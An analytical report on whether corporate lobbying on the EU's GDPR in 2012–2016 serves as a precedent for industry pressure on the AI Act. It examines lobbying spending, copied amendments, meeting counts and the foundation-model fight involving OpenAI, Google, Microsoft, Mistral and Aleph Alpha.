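# GDPR lobbying as a precedent for industry pressure on the EU AI Act

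## The precedent claim and how lobbying in Brussels is measured

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the European Union's main privacy law. The European Commission proposed it in January 2012, the EU adopted it in 2016, and it has applied since 25 May 2018. The Commission proposed the AI Act, the EU's regulation on artificial intelligence, in April 2021, and the EU adopted it in 2024 and amended it in 2026. Google, Microsoft, Facebook and the American Chamber of Commerce lobbied on both laws, and commentators often treat the GDPR campaign as a precedent for the AI Act campaign.

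The precedent claim has a weak version and a strong one. The weak version is that the same companies lobbied on the AI Act a decade later with the same methods. The strong version is that lobbying weakened the GDPR and then weakened the AI Act in much the same way, which requires evidence about outcomes. Such evidence is much harder to find than evidence about lobbying effort.

Much of the source material for either version comes from two organisations. Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO), in Brussels, calls itself a research and campaign group that exposes and challenges corporate influence on EU policy. LobbyControl, in Cologne, is a non-profit funded by membership fees, donations and foundations. Their joint report, *The Lobby Network* (Bank, Duffy and colleagues, 2021), ends with proposals to limit the power of the big technology companies, and in 2023 the two groups ran a petition against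 secrecy in the final AI Act negotiations. Both groups therefore take a side in the dispute they document, but they publish their methods and many of the documents they obtain, so an opponent can check their work.

These two groups' main reports on the AI Act don't connect the lobbying on it to the lobbying on the GDPR. *The lobbying ghost in the machine* (Schyns, 2023), written for CEO, follows the AI Act lobbying from 2018 to early 2023 without mentioning the GDPR. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023) doesn't mention it either, and draws its historical comparison with Big Tobacco instead. CEO argues that lawmakers shut the tobacco companies out and should learn from that in dealing with technology companies. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's *Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU's roll-back* (2026) does discuss both laws, comparing lobby papers with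 the Digital Omnibus, the Commission's November 2025 package to amend them. But the older episode it cites is a 2018 campaign against stricter rules on online tracking, not the fight over the GDPR.

The precedent is largely an inference that readers draw by comparing the watchdogs' work on the GDPR with their work on the AI Act. It may still be right, but the watchdogs do not argue for it in these reports or say what would count against it.

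### How an EU law is made, and what these two do

Only the Commission can propose an EU law of this kind. The European Parliament, whose members (MEPs) are elected, and the Council, where the governments of the member states sit, must then both agree to the draft. In Parliament, a committee takes charge and names a lead negotiator, the rapporteur, while the other political groups name "shadow" rapporteurs. MEPs propose amendments, most of which never reach the final text. The committee votes on a version, and the full Parliament adopts its position. Meanwhile, the Council works out its own. Negotiators from Parliament, Council and Commission then settle the differences in closed meetings called trilogues. The Council adopted its position on the AI Act in December 2022, and Parliament adopted its position in June 2023.

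Lobbyists can try to influence the text at each stage, but outsiders can see some stages much better than others. Anyone can request the minutes of Commission meetings under freedom-of-information rules, but MEPs are exempt from such requests. Schyns notes that Council diplomats do not have to declare their meetings with lobbyists.

The GDPR governs how companies and public bodies handle personal data. It replaced a 1995 directive, which required each country to pass its own law to a common standard. The GDPR is a regulation, so it binds everyone directly. It gives people rights over their data, including the right to have it erased, and it applies to companies outside Europe that serve Europeans. Fines can reach four per cent of annual turnover. *The Politics of Datafication* (Hildén, 2019), a doctoral dissertation on the law's drafting, notes that fines this severe had previously existed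 only in competition law.

The AI Act sorts AI systems by risk. The Commission's original draft banned a few uses outright, such as social scoring. It required high-risk systems, meaning those in listed sensitive areas such as hiring, education, policing and migration, to pass an assessment before going on sale. Schyns cites an estimate that 10 to 15 per cent of all AI would fall into this group. The draft set disclosure requirements for chatbots and deep fakes, and almost no requirements for spam filters and video games. It contained no rules for foundation models, which developers train on broad data and which can serve many purposes. Negotiators added rules for these models later, and much of the later lobbying concerned them.

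### "Most heavily lobbied"

The description of the GDPR as one of the most lobbied EU laws goes back to people involved in the fight over it. Viviane Reding, the commissioner who proposed the law, called the lobbying "absolutely fierce" and said she had never seen such a heavy operation. Eva Lichtenberger, a Green MEP, called it "one of the biggest lobby wars of all times". Both remarks appear in *Crowdsourced lobby exposé shows Internet giants have footprints on our data privacy laws*, which CEO published in February 2013. *Lobbyists' demands were 'copied into law by MEPs'* (Hastings, 2013), published the same month, quotes Lichtenberger again ("it must be the most intense") and reports privacy campaigners' view that Parliament had never seen lobbying like it. In 2019, Hildén wrote that observers widely regarded the GDPR as one of the most lobbied laws in EU history.

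These impressions have some value because they come from experienced people, but none of those people offered a measurement of the lobbying. They also wanted a strict law, which gave them a strong reason to portray their opponents as a large and powerful group.

CEO's own article gives a further reason for caution. The group wrote that aggressive lobbying and amendments copied from lobby papers were nothing unusual in Brussels. In 2013, the website LobbyPlag matched lobby papers against MEPs' amendments and let the public see the copying, which was new. The GDPR's reputation may therefore rest partly on how visible the lobbying was, and not only on how much of it there was.

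Amendment counts look like a firmer test. Corporate Europe Observatory put the normal number at 50 to 100 per law, and reported more than 1,600 for a directive on hedge funds a few years before the GDPR. The usual figure for the GDPR is about 4,000, which includes amendments from the lead committee and the committees that gave opinions. The usual figure for the AI Act is over 3,000, and it generally covers only the two committees that led jointly, Internal Market and Civil Liberties. Both are widely repeated round numbers, and the gap between them means little because they cover different sets of committees. The order of magnitude for the AI Act looks sound, since Schyns gives no total beyond "thousands" but quotes amendments numbered as high as 2,284. Both laws drew far more amendments than normal, so the GDPR does not seem unique.

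A count of amendments is evidence about lobbying only if someone traces who wrote them. On general-purpose AI, for example, the Greens and the Left tabled amendments 1415, 1424 and 1455, under which any AI system with indeterminate uses would count as high-risk. Amendment 2284, from the conservative ECR group, would have kept general-purpose systems as such outside the law. Each of the four adds one to the total, but the first three contain the same demand, and only the last resembles what Google and Microsoft were asking for. A long law on which the political groups disagree will attract thousands of amendments even without lobbying. CEO cites research that traced the amendments to the hedge fund directive and attributed two-thirds of them to the industry or its lobbyists.

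### The money

Spending figures come from the EU Transparency Register, a public database in which organisations that lobby the EU institutions declare their budgets. In 2021 Bank and colleagues used it to estimate what the digital industry spent on lobbying. They began with 1,277 entries that declared an interest in the digital economy, kept the companies whose business was digital goods or services, and added missing names from a Forbes list and the main trade associations' member lists. The result was a list of 612 companies, groups and associations, which together spent over €97 million a year.

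The register records budgets in bands. To keep the total conservative, the researchers used the bottom of each band, except for the lowest, where they used the middle. They acknowledged other defects in the data. Companies declare their own figures, and hardly anyone checks them. The figures can be a year or two old, and they often omit lobbying of national governments, which a company would lobby to influence the Council.

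The two groups repeated the exercise and arrived at €113 million for 2023 and €151 million for 2025, as Stieffatre (2025) reported in *Lobbying by major digital companies targeting EU legislation is at an all-time high*. The 2025 total is 55.6 per cent higher than the 2021 total, but some of that growth comes from covering more organisations, 733 in 2025 according to TechCentral.ie (2025), against 612 in 2021. Average spending per organisation rose from about €158,000 to €206,000, or some 30 per cent before adjusting for inflation, which is still a large increase but not much more than half the headline figure.

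In June 2026 the watchdogs put technology companies' spending at €73 million. This figure is not directly comparable with the €151 million because it comes from a different series, which covers every sector but only the biggest spenders. Daniel Freund's *From Big Tech to Big Pharma* (2026), a summary by a Green MEP, explains that the study covered about 173 companies and associations with budgets above €1 million each, which together spent around €382 million. The €73 million therefore excludes the hundreds of smaller digital firms and associations counted in the €151 million.

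Even the all-sector series is inconsistent from one year to the next. An AFP news story, *Record lobby cash shapes EU pro-business agenda, campaigners say* (2026), gives the increase on 2025 as 7.8 per cent, which implies a 2025 base of about €354 million. Euronews (2025) reported that the total the groups published in February 2025 was €343 million. The difference may be due entirely to companies updating their entries at different times of year.

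No comparable total exists for the years of the GDPR negotiations. Nobody was compiling one; Bank and colleagues describe their 2021 map of the industry as the first. Registration was also voluntary then, so a total built now from old entries would miss anyone who had not registered. Figures for several years do exist for Google, Amazon, Facebook, Apple and Microsoft. Bank and colleagues put the five companies' combined spending at €7.3 million in 2013 and almost €23 million in 2021. *Big Tech Lobbying* (Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, 2020) put it at €21 million, based on declarations for 2018 and 2019. By 2025, Meta (formerly Facebook), Microsoft and Apple alone had reached about €24 million.

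The five big American companies' declared lobbying budgets during the GDPR campaign were about a third of what they were when the AI Act arrived. The register doesn't show how much of the difference is real growth and how much is better reporting. Other companies also lobbied on the GDPR. Hastings reported that MEPs had taken amendments from credit companies, which a count of technology firms would leave out. Spending data can neither confirm nor refute the claim that the GDPR was the most lobbied law of its time.

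### What counts as evidence of influence

To judge whether lobbying effort had any effect, researchers and campaigners rely on evidence of access, copied text, and what political scientists call preference attainment.

Access is measured by who met which officials and how often. Watchdogs counted these meetings in detail for the AI Act, but the records are incomplete. When Schyns collected them, only rapporteurs and shadow rapporteurs had to report their meetings, and some did so only after CEO contacted them. Parliamentary assistants did not have to report theirs, and one of them told CEO that good lobbyists prefer to see the assistants, who do the drafting. Even a complete record would not show whether a meeting changed anyone's mind. Industry is also not always on one side of the argument. Bank and colleagues found that companies and trade associations accounted for 202 of 271 Commission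 contacts on two laws about online platforms, but the same report describes publishers, hotels and small online retailers calling for stricter rules.

Copied text is stronger evidence, because an amendment that repeats a company's paper word for word almost certainly took its wording from the company. But the amendment may have failed in committee, or it may have said what the MEP wanted to say anyway. Malcolm Harbour, one of the MEPs accused in 2013, made roughly the second argument when he told Hastings that he had judged these amendments the best after wide consultation. Opponents added that MEPs on the privacy side copied from their own allies. Looking for copied text also misses anything a lobbyist achieves in conversation or by persuading an official to leave a sentence out.

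Preference attainment ignores the process and compares what a group asked for with the text of the law. Christou and Rashid use it in *Interest Group Lobbying in the European Union* to study the GDPR's right to be forgotten, and they state explicitly that it measures success, not influence. A group may get what it wanted by luck, because lawmakers wanted the same thing. Hildén reduces this problem somewhat by comparing lobby positions with each institution's draft in turn, which shows the stage at which the text moved towards one side.

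Christou and Rashid also draw on a finding that is in tension with the precedent claim. Lobbyists can change a proposal more easily when few other groups and little of the public are paying attention. As the press and public take notice, opponents mobilise too. Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosures about mass surveillance had that effect on the GDPR. If this is right, lobbyists are not especially likely to win a famous battle, and an intense campaign does not show that the resulting law is weak.

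Whether a law came out weaker also depends on the baseline it is compared with. Comparing it with the previous law shows whether people gained protection. This is possible for the GDPR, which replaced the 1995 directive, but the AI Act had no direct predecessor. Using the Commission's proposal as the baseline isolates changes made during the negotiations, but misses any lobbying that shaped the draft before publication. Using Parliament's position shows what negotiators gave up in the trilogue. However, Parliament adopts that position knowing it will have to bargain, so some retreat from it would be likely even without lobbying.

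## The GDPR, 2012–2016: what industry asked for and what it got

### The proposal and its opponents

On 29 November 2011 the Commission's justice department circulated a draft of the GDPR among the other departments, and copies soon leaked outside the Commission. According to Kuner (2012), several departments gave negative opinions, and the Commission made numerous changes before it released the proposal on 25 January 2012. The leaked draft would have let regulators fine a company up to five per cent of its annual worldwide turnover, as the law firm CMS reported in *A first glimpse of the new General Data Protection Regulation*. The published proposal reduced the maximum to two per cent.

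The leaked draft also contained an Article 42, which would have made it harder for foreign authorities to get Europeans' data under laws such as the USA Patriot Act. European Digital Rights (EDRi), an umbrella organisation for digital rights groups, drew attention to the article in its *Brief overview of the leaked EU Data Protection Regulation*. The January proposal omitted it. The US government had an obvious interest in its removal, but several Commission departments were also unhappy with the draft, and the leak doesn't show who was responsible for removing the article.

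Even after these changes, digital rights groups and privacy regulators welcomed the proposal, and business groups attacked it. The employers' federation BusinessEurope, in *Commission Proposal on a General Data Protection Regulation* (2012), called the fines "excessive and disproportionate" and wanted warnings for first, unintentional breaches. AmCham EU, the American Chamber of Commerce in Brussels, asked for a rethink so that Europe would remain "a desirable place to do business". Rossi (2018), in *How the Snowden Revelations Saved the EU General Data Protection Regulation*, reads this as an open threat to take investment elsewhere. US officials backed the companies. A Department of Commerce official told MEPs that the law would cost jobs, and a Department of Justice official warned that it would make crime harder to fight. In December 2012 the US ambassador, William Kennard, told EU diplomats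 that the law would slow global trade.

Companies hired people who had worked in the EU institutions. Erika Mann, who had been a German MEP for 15 years, led Facebook's team. While in office, she had founded the European Internet Foundation, where more than 70 MEPs met technology companies. During the negotiations, the foundation held events on the reform that were open only to MEPs and lobbyists. In *Lobby groups take CTRL+V of data protection proposal* (2013), EDRi also described firms making the same case in their own names, then through their trade associations, and then through a coalition of those associations.

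### What LobbyPlag found

Many lobby papers contained amendments ready for an MEP to table. AmCham EU's set ran to 89 pages, with its wording printed beside the Commission's. The activists behind LobbyPlag, including the Austrian Max Schrems, had 76 leaked papers to work with. *LobbyPlag brief*, by the British digital rights organisation Open Rights Group, reports the share of amendments containing lobby text for three British Conservatives: 25.45 per cent of Malcolm Harbour's, 23.64 per cent of Sajjad Karim's and 22.73 per cent of Giles Chichester's. All three tabled the same AmCham passage on fines, each in a different committee. It would have required regulators to be more lenient with a company that had taken steps to comply or had ended the violation.

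These percentages measure the share of amendments that contain some lobby text, not the share of words copied. They could also be too low, because LobbyPlag had only the papers that leaked. MEPs also edited what they took. Harbour and Karim started from AmCham's definition of pseudonymous data, meaning data stored under a code or alias instead of a name, and added a clause that loosened it further. Since they went further than AmCham asked, they probably did not need much persuading. The Danish liberal Morten Løkkegaard took a passage on fraud detection from the European Banking Federation and cut part of it.

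Hildén reports that MEPs on the privacy side also copied from lobby groups. The Pirate MEPs Amelia Andersdotter and Christian Engström borrowed extensively from EDRi and the Dutch group Bits of Freedom, as did Eva Lichtenberger, the Green MEP who had complained of a "lobby war". With few exceptions, MEPs on the left copied from civil rights groups and those on the right from business. *David and Goliath* (2019), a paper on privacy lobbying in Parliament, likewise found that the drafting of the GDPR followed party lines rather neatly, so the copying is mainly evidence of who worked with whom.

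LobbyPlag's activists also rated more than 3,100 amendments by their effect on privacy. They judged that 1,263 (about 40 per cent) would weaken the law, 943 (about 30 per cent) would strengthen it and 953 would do neither. However, the raters had a stake in the result, and the count gave trivial amendments the same weight as crucial ones.

Early in 2013 the Internal Market committee became the first to adopt an opinion on the proposal, and EDRi found passages in it copied from AmCham, Amazon, eBay and the trade association DigitalEurope. They covered consent, pseudonymous data, profiling and fines. But the opinion was only advice to the Civil Liberties committee, which was responsible for the law. That committee's rapporteur, the German Green Jan Philipp Albrecht, was an outspoken privacy campaigner.

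Albrecht told *Le Monde* in June 2013 that, of the amendment proposals arriving from outside, more than 80 per cent came from companies, mainly the giants of Silicon Valley. Rossi prints the French original in a footnote, but translates it as "80 percent of those amendment proposals" arriving from abroad, from companies, which could be misread to mean that industry wrote four-fifths of all the amendments. Albrecht was describing the suggestions lobbyists sent in, not the amendments MEPs tabled. LobbyPlag's figures suggest that a much lower share of tabled amendments came from industry, even for the MEPs it singled out.

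### Snowden and the vote in Parliament

By late spring 2013 the law's supporters were pessimistic. On 29 May Albrecht complained that MEPs were doing nothing but watering down existing law. On 6 June Viviane Reding, the commissioner who had proposed the new law, declared that she would not go below the protection of the 1995 directive, the law then in force.

The next day the *Guardian* and the *Washington Post* published the first documents from Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA). They described PRISM, a programme for collecting data from the servers of companies including Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Apple. Reding called PRISM "a wake-up call" and presented the data protection reform as Europe's answer to it. John Higgins, the head of DigitalEurope, objected that she was confusing two issues, because the documents concerned government surveillance.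 He had a point, but the companies had been lobbying alongside the US government for over a year and now had to distance themselves from it.

Conservative MEPs who had criticised the proposal now called for a clause against NSA surveillance. Parliament added one that restricted the handover of data to foreign courts and authorities, much as the leaked Article 42 would have done. The clause is the clearest case of Snowden's effect on the text, and a version of it survives as Article 48 of the GDPR.

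The Civil Liberties committee adopted its report in October 2013. Rossi gives the vote as 48 to 1, with 3 abstentions, but dates it to November, even though the article's reference list includes a statement from the EU's data protection supervisor, dated 22 October, welcoming the result. The full Parliament backed the report in March 2014 by 621 votes to 11, with 22 abstentions.

Most of the lobby text copied wholesale in early 2013 did not reach the adopted text, though some of industry's ideas got through in other words. Hildén used plagiarism software to compare Parliament's additions with the leaked lobby papers, looking for matching phrases of at least six words. The highest match was 16 per cent, with EDRi. AmCham's paper matched 12 per cent, but many of the matching phrases also appeared in the Commission's proposal, and on reading the matches Hildén found only one passage close enough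 to call copying. Hildén considers the individual percentages too unreliable to be worth reporting, and the method can't detect text that Parliament deleted at a lobbyist's request.

### The Council and the final law

Governments had their own objections from the start. Several would have preferred another directive, which would have left more to national law, according to a working paper of the Council of the EU (2012). Businesses lobbied them at home. In October 2012, an EU-US Business Coalition that included AmCham and DigitalEurope sent a joint letter to Dutch officials. Bits of Freedom later obtained many such messages through freedom-of-information requests. The Dutch employers' network VNO-NCW had sent the most. The Dutch government's position resembled the letters in many places, but Bits of Freedom acknowledged that officials might have settled on it before the letters arrived.

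The Council agreed its text in June 2015. Its main innovation was a "risk-based approach", under which a company's duties to assess its processing, consult a regulator or report a breach depend on how risky the processing is. AmCham had asked for this, and BusinessEurope (2015) welcomed it in a paper for the trilogue but still wanted changes to the details. The final GDPR, approved in April 2016, keeps a version of the approach.

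The table follows five provisions through the official texts. A recital is part of a law's preamble. It guides how courts read the articles but cannot create rules of its own.

| Provision | Commission proposal, 2012 | Industry request | Parliament, 2014 | Council, 2015 | Final law, 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum fine | €1 million or 2% of worldwide turnover | Warnings for first, unintentional breaches; leniency for companies that correct them | €100 million or 5%, whichever is higher | €1 million or 2% | €20 million or 4%, whichever is higher |
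| Consent | Explicit; invalid where the company has much more power than the person | "Unambiguous" consent, explicit only for sensitive data; no rule on unequal power | Explicit; rule on unequal power deleted | Unambiguous, explicit only for sensitive data; unequal power mentioned in a recital | Unambiguous, by a statement or clear action; explicit for sensitive data; unequal power in a recital |
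| Legitimate interest (processing without consent) | Interests of the company holding the data | Add the interests of third parties | Adds third parties that receive the data, within people's reasonable expectations | Adds third parties | Includes third parties; a recital names direct marketing |
| Pseudonymous data | No separate category | Separate category with lighter duties | Separate category, with looser rules on profiling | No separate category | No separate category; still personal data |
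| Reporting a breach to the regulator | All breaches, within 24 hours where feasible | No fixed deadline; duties that depend on risk | "Without undue delay"; a recital presumes 72 hours | High-risk breaches only, within 72 hours where feasible | Within 72 hours where feasible, unless a risk is unlikely |

For a company with a worldwide turnover of €10 billion, the leaked draft would have set the maximum fine at €500 million. The Commission's published proposal cut this to €200 million, Parliament raised it back to €500 million, the Council returned to €200 million, and the final law set it at €400 million. This was a worse result for industry than the 1995 directive, which left penalties to each country and under which the British maximum was £500,000. It was also double the ceiling the Commission had proposed. Industry gained only in comparison with the leaked draft and Parliament's position,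 which the final ceiling undercut by a fifth.

Industry also made some smaller gains on fines. The four per cent ceiling covers the more serious infringements, and for others, such as failing to report a data breach, the maximum is two per cent or €10 million. Regulators must also consider whether an infringement was intentional and what the company did to limit the damage. These factors are close to what AmCham wanted, although the Commission's proposal already had a similar list.

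On consent, industry got the wording it asked for. The Commission had proposed "explicit" consent because companies had interpreted "unambiguous" in the 1995 directive so loosely that continuing to use a service could count as agreement. Advertisers and AmCham asked for "unambiguous" back, the Council restored it, and it is in the final law. The resulting rule protects privacy less than the Commission's proposal or Parliament's text would have, but more than the 1995 directive did, because the GDPR requires a statement or a clear affirmative action, and a recital rules out silence and pre-ticked boxes.

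The European Banking Federation and Eurofinas, which represents consumer lenders, asked for legitimate interest to include the interests of third parties, and the final GDPR did so. The 1995 directive already covered third parties to whom a company disclosed data, and the Commission had proposed dropping them, so comparing the final text only with the proposal overstates the loss to privacy. The recital on direct marketing was new, however, and advertisers could cite it.

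Parliament and the Council reversed their usual roles on pseudonymous data. Months after the Snowden revelations, Parliament, the reputed defender of privacy, accepted the separate category that AmCham, Yahoo and the Business Software Alliance wanted. The Council left it out. The final law treats pseudonymisation as a safeguard, and pseudonymised data remain personal data with the full set of rights attached. The Digital Omnibus reopened the question in 2025.

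The change from 24 to 72 hours for reporting breaches was EDRi's request rather than a concession to companies. Hildén found no business group that asked for a longer deadline, because those groups preferred to have no fixed deadline at all. Companies did get a risk threshold, but the negotiators partly retreated from the Council's version, which required a report only when the risk was high. Under the final text, a company must report a breach unless a risk is unlikely. The old directive contained no general duty to report breaches.

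Across the five provisions, industry kept some of the Commission's proposed improvements out of the final law but did not push protection below the 1995 level. The final ceiling on fines was much higher than the one industry had called excessive in 2012.

### Did publicity defeat the companies?

Political scientists agree that business lobbied hard but disagree about how well it did. Rossi argues that its success depended on public attention, or salience, because politicians rely on companies' expertise when few voters are watching and look for other advice when many are. To measure attention, Rossi searched leading newspapers in the five largest EU countries from January 2012 to March 2014 and found that Snowden's disclosures tripled coverage of internet privacy. The committee opinions issued before the disclosures reflected corporate preferences, but Parliament later adopted much of what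 privacy advocates wanted.

Kalyanpur and Newman (2019), in *The MNC‐Coalition Paradox*, add that publicity is especially harmful to foreign companies. Money, expertise and political contacts normally help a multinational, but once the public was watching, privacy advocates could point to Google's and Facebook's lobbying as a reason to distrust the whole business side. An earlier conference version, Newman (2016), *Transnational Policy-Making, Issue Salience, and the Development of Privacy Regulation*, describes a test of the argument on five key components of the law, using leaked business papers.

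Laurer and Seidl (2021), in *Regulating the European data-driven economy*, mapped alliances among 103 actors in the debate using discourse network analysis, which links people and organisations that take the same positions in public. Before Snowden's revelations in June 2013, the law's supporters formed a smaller and looser group than its opponents. Afterwards the supporters were the stronger and more tightly connected side. Laurer and Seidl conclude that the revelations saved the law from being watered down.

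The timing fits Snowden's disclosures, and the change in what conservative MEPs said is hard to explain without them. It is less certain that Parliament would have adopted a weak law otherwise. The captured opinions came from advisory committees, and the lead committee had a privacy campaigner, Albrecht, as rapporteur from the beginning. But even Albrecht was surprised that the committee took only two hours to accept amendments making an already strict proposal stricter. Snowden surely deserves some of the credit for the outcome, but not all of it.

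Much of the disagreement between Rossi and Hildén arises because Rossi's study stops at Parliament's vote in March 2014, while Hildén's continues to the final law. Hildén found that the Commission's proposal was closer to the privacy advocates' positions, as Parliament's text mostly was, while the Council's text was closer to those of business. Where Parliament and the Council had amended the same provision differently, the Council's version usually prevailed. Public anger over Snowden's revelations had little effect on the Council.

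A law that resembles the Council's text is not necessarily the law that industry wanted. Governments inserted many exceptions for national rules, and EDRi counted 48 in the Council's draft. In a later series on lobby letters, EDRi blamed industry lobbying for the exceptions in the final law. Hildén's account, which stresses the governments' role, is more convincing, because global companies wanted a single set of rules for the whole EU and the exceptions undermined it. National publishers and direct marketers benefited most clearly from the Council's draft. In a doctoral thesis on the reform, Janciute also stresses the governments' role, citing the exceptions and the powers that national regulators kept as evidence that states remained in control.

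Businesses were also divided over the GDPR. *Choosing lobbying sides* (Atikcan and Chalmers, 2018) used a new dataset of lobbying activity to examine which firms opposed it and why. Finance and retail firms faced particular costs and tended to oppose it, but a large and varied group of firms with "superior lobbying firepower" supported it. Hildén's material suggests some reasons for this support. Nearly everyone liked the "one-stop shop", under which a company operating in several countries deals mainly with one regulator, and European telecoms companies wanted the law to bind their American competitors. Sorting firms into two sides oversimplifies their positions, however, because a company can support a single European law and still spend two years trying to weaken its rules on consent.

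In the most recent study, *Shifting Battlegrounds*, Ocelík, Kolk and Irion (2026) obtained every lobby document from two GDPR consultations and analysed them with a topic model, software that finds themes from words that tend to occur together. They found that firms first argued over what the law should include or leave out, and later engaged with the more specific interests of other groups. The study does not measure whether these arguments worked. Hildén gives an example in which opposition failed. Business groups dominated the consultations before the proposal, and many of the more than 100 respondents who discussed the right to be forgotten in 2011 opposed it. The Commission still proposed the right, which had appeared in a 2009 paper from the consumer organisation BEUC, and it became Article 17 of the GDPR.

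## The AI Act, 2021–2024: the fight over foundation models and high-risk rules

### Early lobbying over who should comply

The Commission's 2021 proposal regulated AI according to its use. A company selling software to screen job applicants would have had to meet the high-risk rules, but a company selling a model that could screen applicants, translate contracts or write poems would not. According to Council minutes that Schyns obtained, the Commission saw no need to define general-purpose AI, because the law covered only high-risk uses.

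This left open who would be responsible when one company built a high-risk product on another company's model. Suppose a bank builds a loan-screening tool on a model from Google. Google argued that companies in the bank's position should comply, because they chose the use. But only Google knows what data went into the model, so the bank would have to vouch for data it cannot inspect.

In 2022 France, which then chaired the Council, proposed some duties for makers of general-purpose AI systems. In July Google told the Commission that rules on data governance and transparency would be "difficult or impossible to meet in practice" for such systems. Microsoft wrote to the Czech presidency, which followed France's, that the law needed no section on these systems. BusinessEurope and the US government made similar arguments. BSA, the software industry's association, circulated a letter against the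 proposals, but the European Digital SME Alliance advised its members not to sign because, according to Schyns, exempting the model makers would have left small firms with the duties.

In December 2022 the Council agreed to apply some high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems, but it left the Commission to work out which ones at least a year and a half later.

Few companies opposed regulation altogether. *AI Regulation in the European Union* (Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith, 2023), a peer-reviewed study, analysed 505 responses to the Commission's 2020 consultation. Every type of organisation supported some mandatory requirements. Businesses worried less about AI than other organisations did and wanted laxer rules, and the gap was wider in countries with strong AI industries. The study measures what organisations wanted before the Commission proposed the Act, so it cannot show which of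 them got it.

OpenAI joined the lobbying in 2022. It met Commission officials in June and sent them and the Council a seven-page paper in September. Perrigo (2023) published the paper in TIME the following June, in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*. OpenAI argued that GPT-3, the precursor to ChatGPT, was not itself high-risk, although customers could use it in high-risk ways. It asked lawmakers to drop an amendment that would have classed a system as high-risk if its text or images could be mistaken for human work. It also wanted exemptions for minor uses in hiring and education, such as drafting job descriptions or exam questions.

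The amendment was missing from the text Parliament adopted in June 2023 as its position for the trilogue. "They got what they asked for," Sarah Chander of EDRi told Perrigo, whose article mistakenly calls this the final text. Google and Microsoft had also been arguing that general-purpose systems should not count as high-risk, so OpenAI's paper may not have made the difference. OpenAI said that policymakers had asked for the paper. The paper was embarrassing because it became public while Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was touring the world calling for AI regulation.

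### Parliament's rules and the lobbying of 2023

ChatGPT's release in November 2022 made general-purpose AI the main subject of the negotiations. In March 2023, Parliament's two rapporteurs, Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, proposed classifying systems that write complex text without human oversight as high-risk. Axel Voss, a conservative MEP, objected that this would cover many activities that were not risky at all. MEPs registered 67 meetings on AI that month, more than in any other month of the year up to October.

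Parliament dropped the proposal and wrote a new Article 28b for foundation models. Every provider of such a model would have had to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy, using suitable methods such as evaluation with independent experts. Providers of generative models such as ChatGPT would also have had to publish a summary of the copyrighted material in their training data. Parliament adopted its position by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to its official summary, *Artificial Intelligence Act*. Chander thought the rules for models were much narrower than Parliament's earlier plans. Altman said that OpenAI would leave the EU if it could not comply, then withdrew the threat.

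*Byte by byte*, by Corporate Europe Observatory, has the most detailed count of lobbying in this period. On 12 October 2023 the data project Parltrack collected every meeting that MEPs had declared, and the group selected those with a title or related field that mentioned AI in any language. It found 277 for the year to date. Companies and trade associations had 185 of them, or two-thirds, and civil society had about a tenth. Senior Commission officials had held 97 meetings on AI, 84 with industry (including ten with Google), 12 with civil society and one with academics.

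Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) later put the corporate share of the Commission meetings for all of 2023 at 78 per cent, down from 87 per cent in the first count. If both counts used the same method, the corporate share was much lower in the last months of the year.

These counts miss undeclared meetings and conversations with parliamentary assistants. A keyword search also misses meetings filed under vaguer headings, such as digital policy, and includes AI meetings unrelated to the Act. Most seriously, neither count includes lobbying of national governments, and much of the lobbying that mattered in autumn 2023 took place in Paris and Berlin.

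During the trilogues, Google, Microsoft and Meta sent lobby papers to the Swedish government, and Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO) obtained several of them. Meta's ran to 134 pages and copied the layout of the negotiators' own working document, with columns for the positions of the Commission, Parliament and Council. Meta put its own wording for dozens of provisions in the fourth column, where the negotiators would enter their compromise.

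Microsoft praised Parliament's approach to models but wanted to remove the references to independent experts and exempt models that were not on the market. Google wanted rules only for the most capable models, and only when someone used them for high-risk purposes. Both companies wanted the duty to label AI content to cover only images, audio and video, or only deep fakes, which would have left out text. Both also asked for the copyright summary to be deleted, which Microsoft called "disproportionate and burdensome". Meta said the Act was the wrong place to regulate copyright.

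On 13 October Microsoft sent governments an updated paper asking for rules on only the most capable category of models. Four days later the press reported that negotiators were considering a special tier for such models. CEO treats the timing as proof that Microsoft had inside knowledge of the talks. Microsoft probably did, but the idea was not secret, since Google had suggested a similar limit in early September. Unlike Microsoft, Google asked negotiators to reject the new tier.

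### Mistral, Aleph Alpha and their governments

At the end of June 2023, two weeks after Parliament's vote, 150 European companies warned in an open letter that the Act would endanger Europe's competitiveness and "technological sovereignty". They argued that companies developing foundation models would face disproportionate costs and liability. One of the letter's initiators was Cédric O, a former French secretary of state for digital affairs who had become an adviser to Mistral AI, a Paris start-up a few months old.

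Mistral had 22 employees, but its representatives met the head of the Commission's digital department just over two months after its founding. Over the summer it opened a lobbying office in Brussels under Cédric O, according to *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act*, a Social Europe article by Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory. President Macron invited Mistral and another start-up, Dust, to dinner. Dust's founder, Stanislas Polu, wrote afterwards that he had never said something one week and seen the head of state announce it the next.

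CEO points out that O had called for more regulation of AI while in office in 2022. It also reports that the French transparency authority had barred him from lobbying his former colleagues in government, and that French senators criticised his role. The French government had changed its position too, having proposed rules for general-purpose systems in 2022. O's access may explain part of the change. But by 2023 France also had a promising model developer that it had lacked a year earlier, and the government might have changed course for that reason without any lobbying.

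In Germany, Aleph Alpha had 12 meetings between June and November 2023 with ministers and state secretaries, including Chancellor Olaf Scholz and the economy minister, Robert Habeck. Its founder, Jonas Andrulis, also attended the cabinet's retreat in August. In lobby papers that LobbyControl obtained, the company argued that the law should regulate applications of AI, not the models themselves. The German government adopted the same position.

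Meanwhile, Spain, which chaired the Council in the second half of 2023, was negotiating a compromise with Parliament. It would have imposed some duties on all foundation models and stricter ones on a top tier of "very capable" or "high-impact" models. Verfassungsblog (2023) describes the stricter duties as testing before release, in which people try to break the model's safeguards, and outside audits afterwards. About ten providers would have fallen into the top tier, including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Meta and Amazon. Agence Europe's *AI Act, co-legislators attempt to reach agreement on foundation models* reported that Spain also proposed to abolish the exemptions for open-source models. This would have directly affected Mistral, which released its models openly.

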